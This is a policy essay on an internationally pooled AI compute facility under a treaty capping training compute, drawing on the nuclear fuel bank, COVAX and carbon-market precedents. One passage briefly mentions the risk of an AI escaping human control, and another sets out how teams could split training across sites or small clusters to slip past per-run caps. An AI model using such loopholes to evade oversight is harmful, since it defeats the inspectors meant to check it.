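| The chips age | A guarantee measured in computing done, with a replacement fund | Replacements still depend on exporters |

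Using several sites protects members against a host state better than immunities do, because it still helps after the host has broken its word. If the 10,000 chips were divided equally among five countries, losing one site would take away a fifth of each member's computing time. Dividing the chips would slow most computing projects badly, but it matters little under a per-run cap, because a site with 2,000 H100s could finish the largest legal run in about six days. Users would need copies of their data and unfinished models at a second site, or they would lose those along with the chips.

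Chip-exporting countries are harder to deal with. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, reports that LUMI-AI has a French state-owned builder and European cooling and networking, but its chips come from the American company AMD. Six European countries and the EU together still need an American supplier, and Dennis and colleagues mention that current export controls mostly limit the spread of advanced chips. A pool could buy from both American and Chinese companies so that neither government could stop it alone. The treaty should also require exporting members to license replacement chips up to the pool's agreed size. Otherwise, they could let the pool wear out without formally closing it.

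Funding can be insecure even for a popular programme, as American experience shows. When the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced up to $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre, Congress had still not authorised a full-scale version, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* notes that the NSF award behind ACCESS, an older American scheme for sharing computing time, is due to end in 2027. The NSF may well renew it, but a country that had given up its own chips would want a firmer guarantee of access.

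Gifts from companies are even less secure. Voltage Park, a cloud company, promised NAIRR one million H100-hours, according to NSF. That equals about 114 chips for a year, slightly more than one state's share in the example, but the donation ends once those hours are used. By January 2026, three of NAIRR's other donated cloud services, from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, were "On Pause", according to Dahan and colleagues.

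A prepaid reserve would protect users for a limited time if every funder left. At $2 an hour for each H100, a pool of 10,000 would cost about $175 million a year, so a reserve of $525 million could keep it running for three years. Members could use that time to find new funders. They could also build their own clusters if the treaty released them from the limit on clusters when the pool failed.

While the machines still work, a small state is most likely to lose access by being suspended. Voting thresholds make it harder to suspend a state for political reasons, but members also need a list of the acts that justify suspension, such as hiding the purpose of a training run. Ostrom's principles, as Garrido-Merchán describes them, include penalties that grow with the seriousness of the offence and quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. A pool could first stop the job, then suspend the team, and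 suspend the country only if its government was responsible.

Arbitration would have to be fast, because a ruling after two years would do little to help a health service that had lost its AI system in the meantime. An independent panel could decide within a month, and a state that won should get its lost hours back from the part of the pool awarded on merit. Members who had voted for the wrongful suspension would then lose some of their own time.

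A promise of "100 H100s" would be worth little in ten years because the chips would be outdated. A promise of enough time for one training run at the legal ceiling, plus a fixed share of the pool, would keep its value better. If the states lowered the ceiling because training had become more efficient, a run at the ceiling would need less compute, but the fixed share would keep the guarantee from shrinking with the ceiling.

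### The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has already built a guarantee of supply for states that accept limits on a dangerous technology. Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. The plants that enrich it can also make material for bombs, so governments worried about proliferation want fewer countries to build them. But a country that imports its fuel has to consider what it would do if its suppliers cut it off for political reasons.

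The IAEA keeps a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan, enough to fill a typical large reactor once or supply about three of its regular refuellings. The reserve cost about $150 million, including the uranium and roughly 20 years of operation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, gave $50 million with backing from the investor Warren Buffett, and most of the rest came from the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway.

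A state can buy from the bank if its fuel supply has been interrupted and it cannot get fuel commercially or from another government. It must have an agreement that puts all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection. The IAEA must also have found no diversion of declared material, and its Board of Governors must not be considering any problem with the state's compliance. The buyer pays the market price in advance, so the agency can refill the bank. If the conditions are met, the Director General can approve the sale without asking the Board to vote on that country.

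This arrangement uses several of the remedies in the table. The IAEA owns the uranium, its agreement with Kazakhstan gives it legal immunities, and donors have paid in advance. The agency also signed transit agreements with Russia and China because Kazakhstan is landlocked. The written criteria are the part most worth copying, since they reduce most of a political decision to a check of facts.

They do allow political influence in one way, because a state becomes ineligible while the Board is still considering a problem with its compliance. States in a dispute with the Board are also among those most likely to have lost their suppliers. A compute treaty should therefore exclude only states that an independent body has found in breach, and not those facing an unresolved accusation.

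No state drew on the bank in its first five years. That may be because the commercial market works well, or because the bank's existence discourages suppliers from cutting anyone off, and the record doesn't show which. States have shown that they can agree on such a guarantee and pay for it, but those five years provide almost no evidence of whether Kazakhstan, the transit countries and the IAEA would all keep their promises in a crisis.

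The first pledge of money came in 2006, the Board approved the bank in December 2010, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019. The delay did little harm to the stock because uranium, unlike chips, stays usable for decades.

Developing countries were among the bank's strongest critics. When the Board discussed fuel guarantees in 2009, many feared that the proposals would be used to take away their right to peaceful nuclear technology, including enrichment. They also worried that existing suppliers would continue to dominate the market and that new conditions would apply only to buyers. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained when the Board approved the bank in 2010, with 28 votes in favour and none against.

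The Board overcame enough of this opposition by making clear that states would keep the right to develop their own fuel production. A compute pool could not offer the same assurance, because it would compensate states for giving up the right to build large unsupervised clusters, which is close to what critics of the fuel bank feared. One reactor load in reserve was acceptable to countries that had given up nothing, but a country that had accepted a cap would want computing time every week. The pool would therefore have to offer much more than emergency supply.

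The 10,000-chip pool would also cost more than the bank, whose budget for two decades would pay for about ten months of the pool at commercial rates. The two ideas could still be combined by holding a small reserve of chips for any member that lost access to its usual cloud provider. Unlike stored uranium, those chips could do interruptible work until a member needed them.

### COVAX

COVAX made a much larger promise but delivered a much smaller share of it on time. Gavi, the World Health Organization and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, set it up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world. Rich countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. The initial plan was for every participant to receive doses at a similar rate until it could cover 20% of its population, which was close to equal shares.

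| Date | Doses planned by then | Doses delivered |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2021 | About 100 million | About 38 million, a week later |
| End of May 2021 | About 240 million | About 80 million |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion | Just under 1 billion |
| End of 2023, when COVAX closed | – | Nearly 2 billion, to 146 countries and territories |

The final total was an achievement, and the vaccines saved many lives. But COVAX took three years to deliver what it had planned to deliver in one, and people in poor countries were most at risk in the first year.

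Rich states got vaccines first mainly because they had ordered first. They signed contracts with manufacturers in 2020, often before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, while COVAX was still raising money. By mid-November 2020, countries with about 14% of the world's population had reserved just over half of the doses that governments had ordered in advance. COVAX's rules allowed its rich participants to make these deals. Its promise of equal shares covered only the doses COVAX could get, and by then it was far back in the queue.

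COVAX also relied too heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India, which was supposed to make most of the early doses for poorer countries. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government held back exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. India was in effect the host state, and its government put its own people first, as most governments would. Donations from rich countries later filled part of the gap, but many of those doses arrived at short notice and close to their expiry dates.

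A compute pool could fail in the same way if it began as a promise to buy chips later. Its managers would have to compete with American and Chinese companies for a limited supply, perhaps while a treaty was making chips scarcer. Governments that expected AI to matter for their security would be tempted to fill their own data centres first. If they did, the pool would have very little computing time to divide equally among its members.

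The fuel bank avoided this problem because the IAEA bought the uranium before any state needed it. A compute treaty could do the same by delaying the limit on poorer members' clusters until the pool had installed and tested its chips and built up a cash reserve. CERN's founders set a similar condition when they agreed that their Convention would take effect only after Switzerland had ratified it and most of the funding was committed. If the chips came late, the rich states would have to wait longer for that limit, which would give them a reason to let the pool buy first.

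## Should the pool's compute count against national quotas and the global cap?

A pool that buys its chips early still needs permission to keep them once a cap takes effect. If the treaty caps total compute and divides it into national quotas, it has to specify whose quota, if any, the pool's chips count against. Negotiators could exempt the pool from the cap, or reserve part of the cap for it before dividing the rest among states. They could also count the chips against the states that pay for the pool, or against the states whose researchers use it. The choice determines who gives up chips, and under the last option the poorest states would get nothing from the pool.

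### What the drafts leave open

The published drafts don't answer this question. Scher and colleagues and Miotti don't propose national quotas that a pool could use up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most regulate individual models trained with more than a set amount of compute, from 10^21 FLOP in one proposal to 10^25 in another. An answer for a total-compute cap therefore has to come from reasoning and arithmetic, with some help from climate agreements that faced a similar problem.

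Scher and colleagues include "pooled resource mechanisms" in an appendix that sketches how states might reach their treaty in stages. The mechanisms would spare countries the cost of fully independent AI programmes. States would set them up before the limits on training took effect, but the appendix doesn't explain how to count the pooled chips afterwards.

If negotiators added quotas to either draft without addressing the pool, its chips would probably count against the host state. Scher and colleagues would have each state register the large chip clusters in its territory and update the register at least every 90 days. Miotti would have states report how much advanced hardware they have and where it is. A country with a quota of 1 million chips could then lose half of it by hosting a pool of 500,000, which would make it very hard to find a host.

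### One pool under four rules

Suppose states cap the world's stock at 10 million H100-equivalents, about half of what existed in May 2026. A large holder has a quota of 6 million, a middle-sized holder has 1 million, and other states share 3 million. Forty more states have no quota because they had too few chips.

The pool has 500,000 chips. The large holder pays for 50% of them, the middle-sized holder for 30% and the other quota holders for 20%. Researchers from the large holder use 20% of the computing time, those from the middle-sized holder 10% and those from the other quota holders 30%. The forty states without quotas use the remaining 40%, equivalent to 5,000 chips each.

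The table gives the compute available to each group in millions of H100-equivalents. Where there are two figures, the first is for chips at home and the second for chips in the pool.

| Rule | Large holder | Middle-sized holder | Other quota holders | 40 states without quotas | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 6.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Pool outside the cap | 6.00 + 0.10 | 1.00 + 0.05 | 3.00 + 0.15 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
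| Set-aside before quotas | 5.70 + 0.10 | 0.95 + 0.05 | 2.85 + 0.15 | 0.20 | 10.0 |
| Pool counts against funders | 5.75 + 0.10 | 0.85 + 0.05 | 2.90 + 0.15 | 0.20 | 10.0 |
| Pool counts against users | 5.90 + 0.10 | 0.95 + 0.05 | 2.85 + 0.15 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the pool's chips count against their users' quotas, a state with no quota can't use the pool, and everyone else gives up one chip at home for each pool chip they use. The pool shrinks to 300,000 chips, and every group ends up with exactly as much compute as it would have had without the pool. The rule still seems fair in one respect, because whoever benefits from the chips uses up their own quota.

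The treaty could fix this by giving each of the forty states a quota of 5,000 chips that it could use only in the pool. Those 200,000 chips would have to come out of other states' quotas, so this would amount to a set-aside. If states could trade quotas, the forty could buy some, but they would be paying the large holders for permission to use a facility that was supposed to compensate them.

Counting the chips against funders gives the forty states access, but it means the pool's supporters lose quota as well as money. At $2 an hour for each H100, the middle-sized holder spends about $2.6 billion a year on 150,000 chips in the pool and must also give up 150,000 chips at home, which is 15% of its quota. The large holder loses about 4% of its quota. A state that doesn't fund the pool keeps its full quota, so every government has a good reason to let the others pay.

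This rule would also make the pool fragile, because a funder that left could take back its quota along with its money. If the middle-sized holder left, the pool would have to switch off 30% of its chips, even if a charity offered to replace the lost funding. If every state paid in proportion to its quota, the sacrifice would no longer be unequal, but the result would be the same as a set-aside.

With a set-aside, every quota shrinks by 5%, whoever pays for the pool. The middle-sized holder and the other quota holders get back as much computing as they give up, although some of it is now in a place they don't control alone. The large holder gives up 300,000 chips at home and can use 100,000 in the pool. The rule therefore moves 200,000 chips' worth of computing from the large holder to forty states that had none. The large holder loses 3.3% of its compute, which seems a small loss for the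 cooperation of forty countries, but its negotiators would surely ask for something in return. Members could decide separately who pays, for example by charging dues based on national income, as CERN does.

Leaving the pool outside the cap would be the easiest rule to agree on because no country would have to give up any chips, but it would raise the world total by 5%. If the treaty fixes the size of the pool, this is the same as setting a cap of 10.5 million chips and reserving 500,000 of them for the pool. Negotiators who thought 10.5 million was safe could make that the cap in the treaty.

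The danger is that, if the pool's size isn't fixed, members that had used up their quotas would want to add chips to it and move their own work there. If they doubled the pool every year, it would be as large as the entire original cap in a little over four years.

### Fuel for ships and aircraft

Governments already leave some shared activities, such as international shipping and flights, out of national emissions totals. A ship can carry Chinese goods to Germany under a Liberian flag, burning fuel from Singapore, and it isn't obvious whose emissions those are. Under the reporting rules of the UN climate convention, the country that sold the fuel reports the emissions separately from its national total.

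In the 1990s negotiators considered dividing these emissions by where the fuel was sold, where the airline or shipping company was based, or where the passengers or cargo came from or went. These options are fairly close to counting a pool's chips against its host, its owners or its users. Governments could not agree on any of them, and in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 they left the problem to the UN's aviation and shipping agencies. Singapore had an especially good reason to object to counting by fuel sales. It sells around 50 million tonnes of marine fuel a year, and burning that fuel releases more than twice as much carbon dioxide as everything counted in Singapore's national total.

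Emissions from international aviation and shipping roughly doubled between 1990 and 2019, while the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 60%. Growing trade and cheap flights explain much of the difference, and leaving these emissions out of national targets may explain little. But governments had less reason to slow the growth because they could meet their targets regardless. The aviation agency took until 2016 to agree on a global scheme, under which airlines offset some of the growth in their emissions but face no cap.

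The European Union eventually brought some of these emissions under its own cap, the Emissions Trading System, which limits emissions from power stations, factories, ships and some flights. Companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit. Since 2024 the system has covered all emissions from voyages between ports in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It also covers half of the emissions from voyages with one end outside the area, according to the European Commission's *On the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025). That leaves the country at the other end free to regulate the other half.

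The EU needed careful accounting to make this work. Shipping companies needed allowances for only 40% of their emissions in 2024 and 70% in 2025. To keep this phase-in from loosening the cap, the European Commission scheduled about 54 million spare allowances for cancellation in 2026. The EU also expected some container ships to stop briefly at a port just outside Europe so that less of the journey would count. It therefore ignores such stops at two nearby ports, one in Egypt and one in Morocco.

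A pool outside a compute cap would need similar rules to stop members from moving their work there. The EU's experience suggests that states can bring an excluded activity back under a cap, but this happened 27 years after Kyoto and in only one region. Counting the pool from the beginning would be much easier.

### A reserve for newcomers

The same carbon market provides a precedent for setting permits aside. Existing factories get many of their allowances free, so a new factory that had to buy all of its own would be at a disadvantage. For 2013 to 2020, EU law therefore reserved 5% of all allowances for newcomers, the same share as the pool's 500,000 chips out of 10 million. Up to 300 million of these allowances could go to clean energy projects instead, which left 480.2 million, the starting figure in the European Commission's *Commission publishes first status update for New Entrants'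 Reserve* (2014). Both new plants and plants that increased their capacity could claim allowances from the reserve.

They claimed much less than the EU had set aside. Carbon Pulse, a carbon market news service, reported that about 80% of the reserve was still unclaimed at the start of 2016 and linked this to slow industrial growth. By January 2017, 527 plants had claims on 114.1 million allowances, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes status update for New Entrants' Reserve* (2017). A year later, 70% of the reserve was still available, according to *EU ETS New Entrant Reserve (NER)*, a guide to the scheme.

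The reserve gave newcomers room to enter without raising the cap. It was larger than it needed to be, but unused permits cost very little. Unused chips are expensive, so a compute treaty could reserve the right to 500,000 chips and let the pool buy them as demand grew, as long as the pool had enough working chips to keep its promises from the first day.

Large holders would want to borrow the unused rights in the meantime, and it might be very hard to get them back. The EU handled its unclaimed allowances more carefully, moving them into a separate reserve that controls market supply, according to the European Commission (2021). For the period that began in 2021, newcomers could draw on 331.3 million allowances, including 200 million from that reserve.

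The precedent is weaker in one respect, because a European factory that gets nothing from the reserve can still buy allowances, which cost an average of about 65 euros each at auction in 2024. A state without a compute quota might have no other way to get compute, so it would need much stronger protection for the pool's share. Such protection can be weak, as it is in the law for the UK's separate carbon market. Under the section on *Free Allocation*, payouts from the newcomers' reserve stop when it runs out, and its allowances can also be auctioned, even if this empties the reserve early. A compute treaty should forbid members to use the pool's share for anything but the pool.

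Negotiators would also have to decide what happens to the pool when the cap falls. The EU's emissions cap for sectors other than aviation fell by about a quarter between 2021 and 2026, even though it was extended to shipping during that time. If states lowered the compute cap from 10 million chips to 8 million and cut every allocation by the same proportion, the pool would shrink to 400,000 chips and each of the forty states could use 4,000.

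The EU can similarly reduce every factory's free allowances by the same proportion if factories are due more than the total available, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. But proportional cuts would be harsh on a state whose only compute is in the pool. Keeping the pool at 500,000 would reduce the large holder's quota from 4.56 million to 4.5 million, a further loss of only 1.3%.

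A set-aside is therefore the best of the four rules for a guarantee of access. It keeps the world total at the level set by the treaty, gives access to states without quotas and doesn't penalize the governments that fund the pool. Its success in Europe is only moderate evidence that it would work for chips, because the EU could enforce its law on factories in its territory, while a large holder that disliked the set-aside could refuse to sign the treaty.

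### When the cap applies to each model

A per-run cap makes most of this accounting unnecessary, because it limits the compute in each training run, however large the pool is. Scher and colleagues use a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. At the speed they assume, 500,000 H100s could reach it in 33 minutes and could legally train nearly 16,000 models of that size in a year. A pool of 5,000 chips would train far fewer models, but under the same ceiling, unless the treaty allowed the pool to exceed it.

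The size of the pool would still matter if the Executive Council used its power under the draft to limit yearly chip production. A pool that replaced 500,000 chips every five years would need an average of 100,000 new ones a year, and the council would have to include them in its limit. But the ceiling applies to the total FLOP used to train each model, which inspectors would have to count wherever the training took place.

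A treaty with both kinds of cap would need two counts. The pool's chips would come out of the set-aside regardless of which models they trained. The FLOP used to train each model would count towards that model's ceiling, whoever owned the chips. Counting the same work twice would not be unfair, because the two caps limit different things.

### A model trained in two places

Researchers will often want to start a model in the pool and finish it at home, perhaps because they have medical records that can't leave the country. Suppose a team uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP in the pool and 3 × 10^23 at home, for a total of 9 × 10^23, just under the ceiling. Another 2 × 10^23 at home would take the model over the ceiling, to 1.1 × 10^24, although neither site alone would have come close to the limit.

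Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, whether even the first 3 × 10^23 FLOP at home is legal depends on how inspectors classify it. If it continues the first stage of training, the two parts presumably make up one run. If it counts as post-training (further training after the first stage has finished), the limit is 10^23 FLOP and the team has exceeded it.

The draft applies this lower limit to each post-training run and has no explicit rule for adding successive runs together. A team could therefore train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP in the pool, then run ten post-training rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, alternating between the pool and home. No single run would exceed its limit, but the training would total 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve every round in advance and could stop this if they noticed the pattern, but a written rule would be safer.

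Miotti's draft sets the ceiling by the compute required to develop a system, which suggests adding up all of its training, but it doesn't mention models trained at several sites. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues count the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number in the developer's chosen format, whichever is higher. The pool and its members would need to use the same unit, or the totals from different sites couldn't be added together. They would also have to agree on what counts as training compute. Scholefield and colleagues mention a disagreement about whether thresholds should include post-training and the compute used to run a finished model.

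The simplest solution is to attach the count to the model. Each model would have a record of all the FLOP used to train it, at every site, and anyone who trained a copy further would start from the copy's total. Before a run, the site's operator would add the planned FLOP to that total and refuse the job if the sum was above the ceiling. This would add little paperwork, because the draft by Scher and colleagues already requires developers to report an estimate of the total FLOP before any run above 10^22 FLOP. They would only have to add the record of the model they were starting from.

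If two teams download the same model, trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and each adds 10^23, both new models stand at 9 × 10^23. Neither team should have to count the other's work. But if developers then merged the two models by averaging their internal settings, the result would contain the original training and both additions, or 10^24 FLOP. Models that passed the ceiling before the treaty would have no room left, so they would need a different rule. Their records could start at zero, with the 10^23 limit applying to the total of all later training.

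Both the pool and the home state should have a duty to check the record, so that neither can blame the other. Scher and colleagues take a similar approach to banned research. They give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and want all three governments to be responsible for stopping it.

Small clusters would be the main weakness of this system. Sixteen H100s outside a monitored site can add about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to a downloaded model in a year, which is half the ceiling. A team that did this without approval would be breaking the treaty, but inspectors might never find out. The pool could reduce the risk by refusing to release models that were already close to the ceiling, but teams that had trained such models would then have to leave them in the pool.

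## Should the pool be allowed to train above the cap?

Several proposals would let one international laboratory train models above the cap, which would still apply to every company and government outside the laboratory. If a pooled facility had that exemption, a country with hardly any chips could own part of the most advanced AI project in the world. No such laboratory exists, so the arguments about it rest on published plans and arithmetic.

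### Four plans for an exempt laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would allow one highly secure laboratory to train models above 10^24 FLOP and ban such training everywhere else. Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would have a similar monopoly above 10^23 FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues, but Bilge adds a higher limit that nobody, including the laboratory, could pass. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, define their limits by risk instead of FLOP. "Intelsat for AGI", William MacAskill's plan for Forethought, has by far the highest threshold.

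| Plan | Others must stop at | The joint body must stop at |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10^24 FLOP | No fixed limit, but it needs evidence of safety |
| Joint AI Safety Laboratory | 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Joint AI lab (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | A "tolerable" level of risk | An "unacceptable" level of risk, until adequate safeguards exist |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | 10^27 FLOP, unless the project approves more | No fixed limit |

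Any state could join MAGIC, perhaps after the United States, China and a few others founded it. Members would have to enforce the ban, but they might not see the most advanced research. Scientists from many countries could work there if they passed security checks. MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for problems such as curing diseases, and it would share the discoveries with all members after checking that they were safe to release. General-purpose systems might later bring in large profits. Hausenloy and colleagues want members to divide these fairly but don't give a formula.

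The laboratory that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose would start with a core group of countries, although its rules should eventually apply to all. Very high-risk models would have to be both built and run inside the laboratory. A member might therefore receive a vaccine design but never a copy of the model that produced it. Bilge's laboratory would also do research on AI safety.

Countries and very large companies could buy shares in "Intelsat for AGI", and MacAskill wants China to join. Members would divide the profits in proportion to their investment. Countries outside the project that followed the rules would get a smaller part of the profits and could pay for limited use of some models over the internet. But the draft treaty lists the right to buy H100s or better chips as a benefit of membership. A poor country outside the project might have some income and access to a good chatbot,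 but no way to get the chips to train its own model.

MAGIC comes closest to combining an exempt laboratory with a pool. Hausenloy and colleagues mention in a footnote that MAGIC could also run a "compute bank" for remote users. They don't specify who could use it or how much computing power it would offer.

### Why states might want one

The most common argument for an exemption is that it would end the race between AI developers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Finke thinks a single project could balance development against safety better than competing companies can. MacAskill agrees and thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

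Most of the reduction in racing would come from the ban itself, since nobody could legally race above 10^24 FLOP whether or not an exempt laboratory existed. The exemption might still make the ban last longer, because governments could find it hard to give up new medicines and economic growth indefinitely. A government would also have less reason to cheat if it already owned part of a legal project that was ahead of anything it could build in secret.

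A joint laboratory would also give more governments some control over advanced AI. MacAskill's plan relies partly on the founders' kill switches for the data centres, and on keeping half of the computing power in founding countries other than the United States. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt its models and give each of the nine founders part of the encrypted files, so that nobody could unlock a model unless six founders agreed. The switches and the encryption would guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres after the project built AGI.

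*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) uses "kill switch" for a broader emergency system. Officials would watch for danger, alert one another and quickly stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would practise regularly, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Both kinds of switch would be useful against a dangerous AI system, but neither belongs in a data centre that also serves ordinary users. If the pool shared a building with an exempt project, a quarrel between two founders could shut down computers that a health service in a third country relies on.

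Cost is another reason to build the largest models together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. On the trends of that time, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030 and would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. MacAskill suggests that the largest run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and wants the project to pay for runs three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen.

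The argument is weaker for models just behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as near the state of the art in August 2025. At the speed they assume, and with H100s rented at $2 an hour each, a run of that size costs about $1.7 million, and even 10^26 FLOP costs about $56 million. The full cost of such a model is much higher because developers also pay for researchers, data and many experiments. But the cost of the final run alone is not a strong reason for governments to pool their money unless they want much larger models than these.

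The threshold in the draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" also fits badly with the plan's aim, which MacAskill describes as ending frontier training outside the project. Developers could still train models with up to 10^27 FLOP without permission, more than 300 times what DeepSeek-V3 took. MacAskill expects that the threshold might change as algorithms improve, and it might have to fall a long way before the project had a real monopoly.

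### Does joint ownership make training safer?

Critics of an exemption reply that a model too dangerous for a company to train is just as dangerous in an international laboratory, because if the AI escapes human control, it makes little difference who owned the computers. They also see a dilemma in choosing the threshold. If governments are sure that training just above the cap is safe, they will want to do it themselves, and if they aren't sure, the joint laboratory shouldn't do it either.

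This argument is strong for accidents that happen because nobody understands the technology well enough, since joint ownership doesn't improve anyone's understanding. It is weaker for accidents caused by haste or poor security, because one careful laboratory is probably safer than a dozen in a hurry. But if everyone obeys the cap, the other laboratories wouldn't be training above it anyway, so the exemption has to be safe compared with no training above the cap at all.

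Miotti would let MAGIC build a powerful system only after its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. Miotti admits that experts don't yet know how to produce such evidence, so if MAGIC followed this rule strictly, it could not use most of its exemption for now.

An exempt pool might still have useful work to do. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for designs that are easier to understand and control. It would try to match existing abilities safely before moving beyond them, and would stop if it couldn't prove the new systems safe. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so even work at that level would exceed the cap twentyfold. This is probably the most defensible use of an exemption, because other developers have already trained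 models of that size and people have used them for years.

"Intelsat for AGI" instead proposes a project that would eventually build superintelligence. The project's members would agree on a "responsible scaling policy" by a two-thirds vote. AI companies already have policies of this kind, which tie safety measures to the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Miotti objects that under these policies, development counts as safe until a test finds otherwise. A treaty could fix some of the other problems Miotti raises, such as the lack of outside enforcement, but the project could still continue without proof that the next model was safe.

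Even a careful laboratory could accidentally weaken the cap by sharing its research. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a method for getting the same abilities from a smaller model could make the largest models much more powerful if it spread. Under a cap, the same discovery would let everyone else do more within the legal limit. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet the laboratory's research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. That might be a sensible precaution, but members would then have paid for results they couldn't see.

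A successful project could also become very powerful compared with any one of its members. Finke thinks most states would find this an unusual thing to want. MacAskill worries about bureaucracy, slower innovation and the abuse of concentrated power, and only tentatively favours an international project.

Some critics would rather have governments negotiate a treaty with red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross, and then set up an inspectorate like the IAEA to check compliance. They think weak enforcement harms AI safety more than a lack of research does. They also expect companies to resist merging into one project, and without a merger a new public laboratory would probably lag behind them.

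The critics are right that inspections should come first, because even MAGIC would need inspectors to make sure nobody else was training large models. But states could eventually have both institutions. Belfield proposes combining an international inspectorate with a shared American and allied project, and would let states import advanced chips only if the inspectorate had certified their rules.

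### Exceptions that would come later or cover less

Scher and colleagues would put off the decision about a joint laboratory. They suggest that states might require a globally monitored project before lifting the halt on larger training runs. States might also require a multi-year record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems do what people intend), broad agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. The joint project would then operate above the cap only as part of a cautious restart, not while everyone else had to stop.

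Finke points out a risk in making the project a condition for lifting the halt. If the treaty required a particular state to take part, that state would have great power to keep the halt in force by staying out. The treaty could instead require a minimum number of participants without naming them, although a project without the United States or China would reassure nobody.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body permit training above 10^24 FLOP for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the body's head considered safe. The United States or China could veto the decision. *Article IV*, a related draft on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead require a two-thirds vote of the council.

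A pool could use these exceptions without any special status. Suppose its members needed 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model to read medical scans. A pool of 10,000 H100s could finish the run in about six days. Inspectors would have to approve one model for one purpose, which is much easier than deciding whether to trust an institution with everything it might build. They would still have to watch for developers who called a general-purpose model "medical" to get around the cap.

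### A pool that stays below the cap

The pool should probably have no general exemption from the cap, because an exempt laboratory and a shared computing service need opposite kinds of security. MAGIC would cut off its sensitive systems from outside networks, monitor its scientists' lives and restrict what they could publish. A pool has to let researchers in a hundred countries log in from home. If the two shared a site, either the laboratory would be too exposed or the users would face rules most of them didn't need.

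Runs above the cap would also compete with members' guaranteed runs for chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much computing as 100 runs at the 10^24 ceiling. In a pool with 100 members, training one such model would use as much computing as every member's guaranteed run for the year. The members might agree to this once for a model they all wanted, but an exempt laboratory would want to do it repeatedly.

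A pool without an exemption would still have enough chips to break the cap. The table shows how quickly different sites could do so at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

| H100s at one site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 19 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 500,000 | 33 minutes | 6 hours | 2 days |

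Large sites are easier to find and inspect than small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every declared site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Inspectors already nearby could reach a site with 10,000 H100s before an illegal run passed the ceiling, but they would arrive far too late at a site with 500,000.

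Training above 10^24 FLOP would be a serious breach of the treaty, but it would not immediately produce a new kind of AI. A pool of 10,000 chips could match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 in three and a half days. A host state that seized the pool would need about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP. During that time, other states could apply sanctions, stop deliveries of spare parts or disable the site.

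If the chips were divided among five countries, a host would need much longer to reach 10^26 operations. With only 2,000 chips, it would take 19 months, unless the host could link them to other chips. The pool could also connect some of its chips with slow cables. Scher and colleagues explain that, with the methods of 2025, chips connected this way can run finished models but can't do large-scale training. Slow cables would suit the part of the pool that served schools and hospitals, but researchers who wanted to train models would need faster links.

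### What a fixed cap permits as algorithms improve

All of these times assume that training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that it falls to about a sixth. After three years, the computing needed would be 1/27 of the original amount at the first rate and about 1/200 at the second.

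| Years after the cap starts | Worth of a 10^24 run at threefold gains | Worth of a 10^24 run at sixfold gains | Time for 10,000 H100s to match an original 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
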